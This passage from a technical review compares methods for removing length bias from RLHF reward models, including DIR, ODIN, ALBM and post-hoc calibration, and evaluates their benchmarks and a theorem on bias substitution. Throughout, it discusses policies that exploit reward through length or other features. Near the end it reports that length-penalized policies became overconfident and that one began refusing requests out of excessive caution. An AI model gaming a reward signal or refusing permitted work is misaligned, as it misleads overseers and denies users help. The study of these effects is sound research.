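ODIN, ALBM and FiMi-RM all penalize a correlation across responses to different prompts. DIR's classifier receives the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so anything they share cancels out, including a constant c(x). DIR therefore acts directly on the difference that affects the policy. Li and colleagues present relative length mainly as a practical choice, because exact token counts are hard to predict from the features.

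If Δh revealed nothing about b, the reward model would be equally accurate on longer-chosen and longer-rejected pairs, which ODIN's quality head was not.

The label b also has a weakness, because it ignores how much longer one response is than the other. Suppose the two answers differ greatly in length for half the prompts and slightly for the other half. A reward model could score the longer answer two points higher when the gap is large and two points lower when it is small. If people's choices did not depend on the size of the gap, half the longer-chosen pairs would have a margin of +2 and half a margin of −2, and the same would hold for longer-rejected pairs. The margin would then not help predict b, yet the policy could still earn a higher reward by writing much longer answers.

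### What happened to the length correlation

Li and colleagues trained their reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork preference dataset. Its preferred responses are shorter on average than its rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). The ordinary reward model nevertheless had a Pearson correlation of 0.533 between score and length on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. DIR reduced this to 0.468, the lowest of all the methods tested but only 12% below the ordinary model. By contrast, when Fein and colleagues corrected the older DeBERTa reward model after training, the Spearman correlation between its scores and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067.

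Li and colleagues conclude that Bradley-Terry training can produce a preference for length even when the data have none. This is possible, but the average lengths do not establish it, because a few very long rejected responses could raise the average for rejected responses even if people preferred the longer response in most pairs. The correlation also appears to be pooled across prompts, and DIR minimizes a different quantity.

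RM-Bench's difficulty levels are more informative. The correct response has the more elaborate style, with more detail or formatting, in easy comparisons, while the incorrect response has it in hard ones. A reward model that scores elaborate answers higher will therefore do well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones. The next table shows DIR's accuracy with two weights on the debiasing loss.

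| Debiasing weight | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 47.9% | 69.4% |
| 10 | 74.9% | 64.4% | 70.2% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 10 reduces the difference in accuracy between the easy and hard comparisons from 41 points to 10, so DIR can remove most of the preference for elaborate answers. But the larger weight also greatly reduced accuracy on RewardBench. Li and colleagues used a weight of 1 in their main experiments, so the reward model behind their policy results still had much of this preference.

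### Earlier designs under the same PPO setup

DIR's experiments are also a useful test of the product of experts and ALBM, because they use newer models than the original studies and the same PPO setup for every method. Li and colleagues used 20,000 prompts to train policies starting from two models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, and OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT, which had not. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks covering maths, coding, general knowledge, reading and following instructions. The ordinary reward model is a published model from the Skywork series. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 points per token during PPO.

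| Reward model | From Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | From OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.8 | 55.7 |
| Ordinary | 63.3 | 56.9 |
| Length penalty | 61.4 | 56.5 |
| InfoRM | 62.8 | 55.3 |
| Product of experts | 63.1 | 57.9 |
| ALBM | 63.9 | 57.7 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 59.3 |

DIR has the highest average from both starting models. The product of experts and ALBM stay within a point of the ordinary reward model. The paper gives no spread over repeated runs, so such small differences could easily be noise.

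TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, has a large influence on the first column. Its score rose from 32.6 for the starting model to 55.9 for DIR, which accounts for about three-quarters of DIR's total gain. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to teach a model that many facts, so the policy may have learned to give answers in a form that the grader accepts. Without TriviaQA, the starting model averages 66.6 and DIR 67.5, while the ordinary reward model, the product of experts and ALBM all average between 65.0 and 65.4. DIR still comes first, but its gain over the starting model shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.9.

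These benchmarks mostly check for correct answers and do not test whether a policy is wordy. To test that, Li and colleagues used ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts, with a Qwen3 model as the judge. The DIR policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 54.3% of comparisons with the baseline, which was apparently the starting model, and 41.9% with an early version of GPT-4. Its answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 722 for ALBM and 754 for the baseline. DIR had the highest win rate against every opponent, so its answers were shorter without being worse, at least by this judge's ratings.

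Two further tests compare the policies on open-ended prompts. The AlpacaEval columns show win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, and the MT-Bench columns show win rates against each policy's starting model. "Instruct" and "SFT" stand for the two starting models.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, Instruct | AlpacaEval length-controlled, Instruct | AlpacaEval length-controlled, SFT | MT-Bench, Instruct | MT-Bench, SFT |
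|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.4% | 13.2% | 3.9% | 51.3% | 49.4% |
| InfoRM | 25.2% | 11.0% | 3.7% | 51.9% | 46.9% |
| Product of experts | 26.6% | 11.4% | 3.3% | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| ALBM | 26.8% | 10.6% | 5.1% | 50.6% | 53.8% |
| DIR | 31.3% | 19.7% | 5.5% | 56.9% | 56.3% |

The length-controlled result from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the best evidence for DIR. DIR leads the ordinary reward model by 1.9 points before length control and 6.5 points after it, which suggests that DIR's policy relied less on long answers to win. Length control still lowers DIR's win rate by almost 12 points, so its answers were probably longer than GPT-4 Turbo's.

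The older designs do worse here than in their own papers. After length control, the product of experts scores below the ordinary reward model with both starting models, while ALBM scores below it with one and above it with the other. The MT-Bench differences are less certain because each win rate appears to come from 160 judgments, which gives a standard error of about four points.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the ranking. First, the experiments did not include ODIN as a baseline, so they cannot show whether mutual information improves on ODIN's simpler penalty. Second, Li and colleagues both proposed DIR and ran the comparison. Researchers tend to know best how to tune their own method, and this group had tried seven debiasing weights for DIR on reward model tests before choosing one.

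### DIR without a separate reward model, and with other biases

Li and colleagues also added the debiasing loss to DPO. On ArenaHard, this raised the win rate against the starting model from 44.1% to 49.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 38.6% to 45.3% for the other model. Answers became 2% and 7% shorter, respectively. An existing DPO variant with a length penalty reached 46.6% and 41.0%. All these win rates are below 50%, so every policy trained with DPO scored worse than its starting model.

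Benchmark averages after DPO also improved with DIR, but one published gain is too large. For OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT, the paper reports an average of 60.1 with DIR and 53.3 with plain DPO. The nine DIR scores in the same table average 56.3, so the gain is 3.1 points instead of 6.8.

The detector can target any labeled attribute, and Li and colleagues tried removing length bias and sycophancy together. They used a second preference dataset, HelpSteer3, and added "Yes, you are right." to some of the responses, more often to preferred ones. With 40% of the data altered, the ordinary reward model had a length correlation of 0.481 on RM-Bench. A length detector alone reduced it to 0.424, and detectors for both biases reduced it to 0.445. The model with both detectors had the best accuracy on hard comparisons, at 46.9% against 39.9% for the ordinary model.

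The clearest result concerns formatting. Li and colleagues added a small number of training pairs in which the preferred response differed from the rejected one only in its use of bold type, and similar pairs for lists. The ordinary reward model then favoured bold text in 89.0% of test comparisons and lists in 92.5%. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. An earlier method that penalizes Pearson correlation did about as well, at 50.5% and 53.0%, so mutual information offered no clear advantage in removing this bias. DIR was more accurate than that method on three of the four RewardBench categories. The paper has no comparable test for length, in which the content stays the same and only the number of words changes.

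## What the designs share, and what a low length correlation shows

Every design must use something beyond the preference labels to identify length, then remove or limit its effect on the policy's reward. The table compares how they do this. It includes *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which corrects the scores of a finished reward model, because later work re-tested that correction in detail.

| Design | What identifies length | What the method penalizes or removes | What the policy trains on |
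|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | A small model with noisy input | Nothing directly, but the small model weakens the main model's incentive to learn length | Main expert |
| ODIN | Token count | Correlation of the quality score with length, and overlap between the heads' weights | Quality head |
| ALBM | Token count | Same as ODIN | Quality head plus a prompt-dependent multiple of the length head |
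| ArmoRM | Predicted verbosity rating | Correlation of each other rating with verbosity | Weighted sum of corrected ratings |
| FiMi-RM | Token count, through a fitted curve | Correlation of the score with the curve | Whole score |
| CoLD | Token count and a small model with noisy input | Correlation of the step score with length, estimated verbosity and a fixed amount per token | Corrected step score |
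| CausalRM | Nothing | Information about preferences in the non-causal features | Score from the causal features |
| DIR | A classifier that predicts which response is longer | Information in the features that helps the classifier | Whole score |
| Post-hoc calibration | Character count | Fitted score at each length | Remaining score |

Content is most likely to leak into the length component in the product of experts, whose small model has no length target. The length losses in ODIN, ALBM and CoLD limit this leakage, and FiMi-RM and DIR avoid it because their rewards have no length component.

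The quality component can also still depend on length. The product of experts doesn't penalize this dependence. ODIN, ALBM and FiMi-RM penalize it only across prompts, and ODIN's quality head still scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of test pairs. DIR penalizes it within prompts but ignores the size of the difference in length.

A correction can remove length's effect on the reward and still do harm if people had good reasons to prefer the longer answers. Post-hoc calibration assumes that two responses have the same expected true quality, whatever their lengths. In *CoLD*'s ablation, a length penalty alone shortened the chosen solutions without making them more accurate, and according to the paper, such a penalty may remove useful reasoning steps along with redundant ones. ALBM is the only one of these designs that learns a weight for how much of length's effect to restore for each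 prompt, but that weight can also bring back the annotators' bias.

### Why the published correlations cannot be ranked

Four of the designs have published length correlations from before and after the correction:

| Design | Ordinary reward model | Corrected | Measure | Test data | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 0.387 | 0.235 | Spearman | HH-RLHF | BLOOMZ |
| ODIN | 0.451 | −0.03 | Pearson | OpenAssistant | Vicuna-7B |
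| ALBM | 0.511 | −0.021 | Spearman | WebGPT | Vicuna-7B |
| DIR | 0.533 | 0.468 | Pearson | RM-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |

The base model alone can change how the designs rank by length correlation, so the ranking is not good evidence that ALBM and ODIN work best or that DIR hardly works. In the product-of-experts study, the ordinary reward model built on Alpaca had a correlation of 0.179, lower than the corrected one built on BLOOMZ. The data matter as much. ALBM's correlation was close to zero on WebGPT but between 0.20 and 0.32 in its other four settings.

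ODIN's test pairs came from the same collection as its training pairs, whereas DIR's came from a separate benchmark. A correction is likely to look better on data that resemble its training set. DIR's policies also had the best average results in the DIR paper's own PPO comparison, despite the high length correlation.

The length correlation also depends on how much lengths vary in the test data, even when the reward model's bias stays the same. Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 points per token, and everything else that affects the score has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to length. If the lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the Pearson correlation is about 0.20. If they have a standard deviation of 400 tokens, it is about 0.62.

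The studies also measure length in different units, tokens for ODIN and characters for post-hoc calibration. Token and character counts don't always rank responses the same way, especially when some contain code or tables. All four correlations in the table appear to be pooled across prompts, so each depends on how average score and average length vary between prompts in that dataset.

Only comparisons on the same data can rank the designs, and no study has compared all of them. Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with ODIN, Zhao and colleagues compared FiMi-RM with ODIN, Li and colleagues compared DIR with the product of experts and ALBM, and Zheng and colleagues compared CoLD with the same two. In all four studies, the group's own design outperformed the earlier ones.

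### The gap between the test data and the policy's answers

Even with better measurement, a more basic limitation would remain, because developers check a correction on one set of responses but train the policy on responses it generates itself. Lamparth and colleagues analyse this gap in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

A simple correction fits the score as a linear function of length and other features, then subtracts the length term. Repeating the fit with the corrected score on the same data must give a length coefficient of zero, so this check can't fail. ODIN's test is more demanding because it uses held-out pairs, but those pairs come from the preference dataset, not from the policy. The *ODIN* paper warns that reward models generalize poorly to unfamiliar responses and that a capable policy can learn to produce such responses.

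In DPO, the policy's own probabilities define an implicit reward. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which this reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on answers sampled from the trained policy. Adding a length penalty made the answers shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the implicit reward in 11 of 12 settings.

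The central theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* concerns what a check on fixed data can establish. It distinguishes four outcomes of training on a corrected reward instead of the original one:

- **Success:** the true reward rises and no other unwanted feature changes.
- **Contaminated success:** the true reward rises, but another unwanted feature changes.
- **Bias substitution:** another unwanted feature changes and the true reward does not rise.
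- **Overcorrection:** the true reward falls without such a change.

The theorem states that there are four starting policies that lead to these four outcomes with the same reward model, correction, true reward, test data and β. Any score calculated from the test data alone, including ranking accuracy, length correlation and any combination of them, must therefore be the same in all four cases. This holds even if the score uses the true reward of every test response.

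In the proof's example, each response has three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds them up, but only quality matters. The correction subtracts length from the sum. In the test data, the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, but in answers from the starting policies, length may be correlated with the other two features.

With normally distributed features, training on a linear reward moves each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Subtracting length from the reward therefore changes average quality by

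−corr(length, quality) / β,

where the correlation is the one in the starting policy's answers. The same formula applies to confidence. With β = 0.5, the four cases are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +1 | Contaminated success |
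| 0.5 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.2 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Overcorrection |

Whether the result is success or overcorrection depends on whether the starting policy's long answers are worse or better than its short ones. Test data written by other models or people can't show which is true.

The middle two cases depend on a broad definition that counts any change in an unwanted feature. Confidence falls in both, which many developers would welcome. Reversing the sign of the correlation would make confidence rise by the same amount, so the theorem does not depend on the definition being this broad.

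The theorem shows that scores on test data cannot be sufficient for every starting policy, but they can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimized a policy against each. The Spearman correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the outcome was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Accuracy was informative, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

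The proof also requires the test data to differ from the starting policy's answers. If developers sample the test answers from that policy and know β, they can weight each answer by exp(r/β), normalize the weights within each prompt, and estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable if training favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

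Even with the right responses, ranking accuracy does not measure the scale of the scores. If every score doubles, accuracy stays the same, but the policy behaves as if β had halved. Corrections usually change the spread of the scores, and therefore how strongly the policy responds to them. A two-head model may lose much of its spread when developers discard the length head. The resulting policy could write shorter answers partly because it has moved less from its starting point, rather than because the length bias is gone.

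### Calibration and linear probes under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues tested the gap on five reward models with two published corrections (linear probes and calibration after training). They did not test ODIN or any other two-head model.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reports that its fitted-curve correction raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. Policies trained by DPO on the calibrated rewards also had higher length-controlled win rates. The method needs no training and can calibrate 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor.

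Fein and colleagues' linear probe finds the average difference between the reward model's features for long and short responses to the same prompt, then removes the direction of that difference from the features before the model calculates a score.

For each prompt, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The corrections were fitted on different prompts from those used for testing. In this test, calibration cut the average absolute pooled correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. The table gives the within-prompt correlations for each reward model. The length-controlled win rates compare the answers chosen after each correction with those the uncorrected reward model chose, so 50% means no change.

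| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After calibration | After probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

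After calibration, the within-prompt correlation was negative for all four leading reward models (every model except the older DeBERTa). It changed from positive to negative for all of them but AllenAI-Llama-8B, where it was already negative. It also grew in absolute size for all but Skywork-Llama-8B.

This probably happens because calibration subtracts the pooled relation between score and length, while best-of-N depends on the relation within each prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens with scores of 1.0 and 1.1, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens with scores of 2.0 and 2.1. Within each prompt, 100 extra tokens add 0.1 points. The best-fit line through all four answers rises by 0.42 points per 100 tokens, mostly because the second prompt has higher scores. Subtracting that line brings the pooled correlation to zero, but the longer answer to each prompt now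 scores 0.32 points lower than the shorter one.

On the school maths problems in GSM8K, within-prompt correlations instead rose for all four leading models, from between −0.024 and 0.030 to between 0.074 and 0.146, as we would expect if harder problems draw longer solutions and lower scores. The pooled line would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would reward length. After calibration, the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's chosen answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, though accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points for the other four models.

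The probe, which learns from responses to the same prompt, did better in most cases. It moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five models on AlpacaEval, and its win rate was above 50% for four of them. This supports identifying length by comparing responses to the same prompt, as DIR does, although the test did not include DIR.

A low within-prompt length correlation does not guarantee better answers. The probe brought AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation to −0.011 and produced the lowest win rate in the table. Calibration gave Skywork-Qwen-0.6B the largest negative correlation, yet its win rate rose slightly.

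The length control in the win rates is also imperfect. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. Differences of one or two points could therefore reflect length rather than quality. The test also used a small policy model and selected among its answers without training it.

These results make ODIN's near-zero pooled correlation less reassuring, because its length loss also compares responses to different prompts. They do not show that ODIN has the same problem, because ODIN trains with its length loss and its ranking loss together, and the ranking loss uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. Calibration fits its curve afterwards, without using the preferences.

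### What the survey of 30 methods found

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to establish success as the theorem defines it. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. For two of those, calibration and the linear probe, the evidence comes from the best-of-64 test.

The product of experts, ODIN, ALBM and FiMi-RM are all in the group that comes closest to success. Each has a trained policy that did better than some baseline, but none of the papers measured whether unwanted features other than length changed in that policy's answers. The survey also comments on each design separately:

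- **Product of experts:** both evaluation sets derive from HH-RLHF, and the paper reports no uncertainty.
- **ODIN:** every policy started from Vicuna-7B.
- **ALBM:** the design deliberately keeps some dependence on length, so a remaining correlation is not necessarily a failure.
- **FiMi-RM:** the gains extended to another preference-training method, SimPO, and scores on MT-Bench and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose after DPO. The paper reports no uncertainty for these results.

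The survey leaves DIR and ArmoRM undetermined. ArmoRM's developers trained no policy, so there is no policy to judge. The survey's objection to DIR is that its results don't separate reduced bias from better general performance. Li and colleagues did train policies on both DIR and an ordinary reward model, so the objection seems harsh, but the ordinary model was published separately and could differ from DIR in more than the length correction.

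"Not certified" is a much weaker finding than "failed", because the standard requires developers to list every unwanted feature and measure each one in the trained policy's answers. Even a study that did this could rule out changes only in the features it listed.

Measuring other features matters because a policy that can no longer earn reward through length may exploit something else. The main evidence is the length-penalty runs described earlier, in which answers became shorter but more confident and less accurate. Sycophancy did not change significantly in those runs. In another study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a policy trained with a length penalty began to refuse requests out of excessive caution. Both cases involve a penalty subtracted during policy training, so it is still unknown whether a separate length component has the same side effect.

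### What to measure, and what existing gains are worth

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model by examining the answers that result from using it in best-of-N sampling or a short run of PPO or GRPO. Developers should report changes in quality, length, expressed confidence and sycophancy. The judge of quality should not share the reward model's criteria, or it may reward the same mistakes.

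They also ask for the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, which would show whether the policy is responding to a weaker reward. They recommend using at least two starting models from different families, because the theorem's four outcomes differ only in the starting policy. Length correlations should be calculated within each prompt as well as across all prompts pooled together.

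If quality falls, developers can investigate why by applying only a fraction c of the correction and repeating the policy test for several values of c between 0 and 1. If some partial correction beats the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing something useful.

This test suits two-head models well. Developers could train policies on

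r_Q + (1 − c) · r_L,

where c = 0 keeps the whole length component and c = 1 discards it, as ODIN does. The same runs would supply the constant-weight baseline missing from the ALBM study, and so help to show whether a prompt-dependent weight is worth the trouble.

Each of these tests depends on a decision about how reward should relate to length. Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference when correctness is the same, so that a wrong answer can't beat a right one by being longer or shorter. They don't require rewards to be unrelated to length everywhere. This is easy to test on maths problems because a solution can be padded or compressed without becoming wrong. For open-ended questions, adding words usually adds or changes some content, and people have to judge whether it was worth adding.

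The improvements researchers have measured in policies still count despite the lack of certification. The theorem applies to scores calculated on fixed test data. Lamparth and colleagues say it doesn't cover policy evaluations such as length-controlled AlpacaEval, which they accept as an approximate measure of whether the true reward rose. Students' preference for ODIN's answers over equally long ones from a length-penalized policy is evidence of a benefit, whatever the quality head's length correlation. The students could have missed errors or unjustified confidence, so their ratings can't show that nothing else got worse. But a developer choosing a reward model today has better reason to rely on those comparisons than on a correlation of −0.03.
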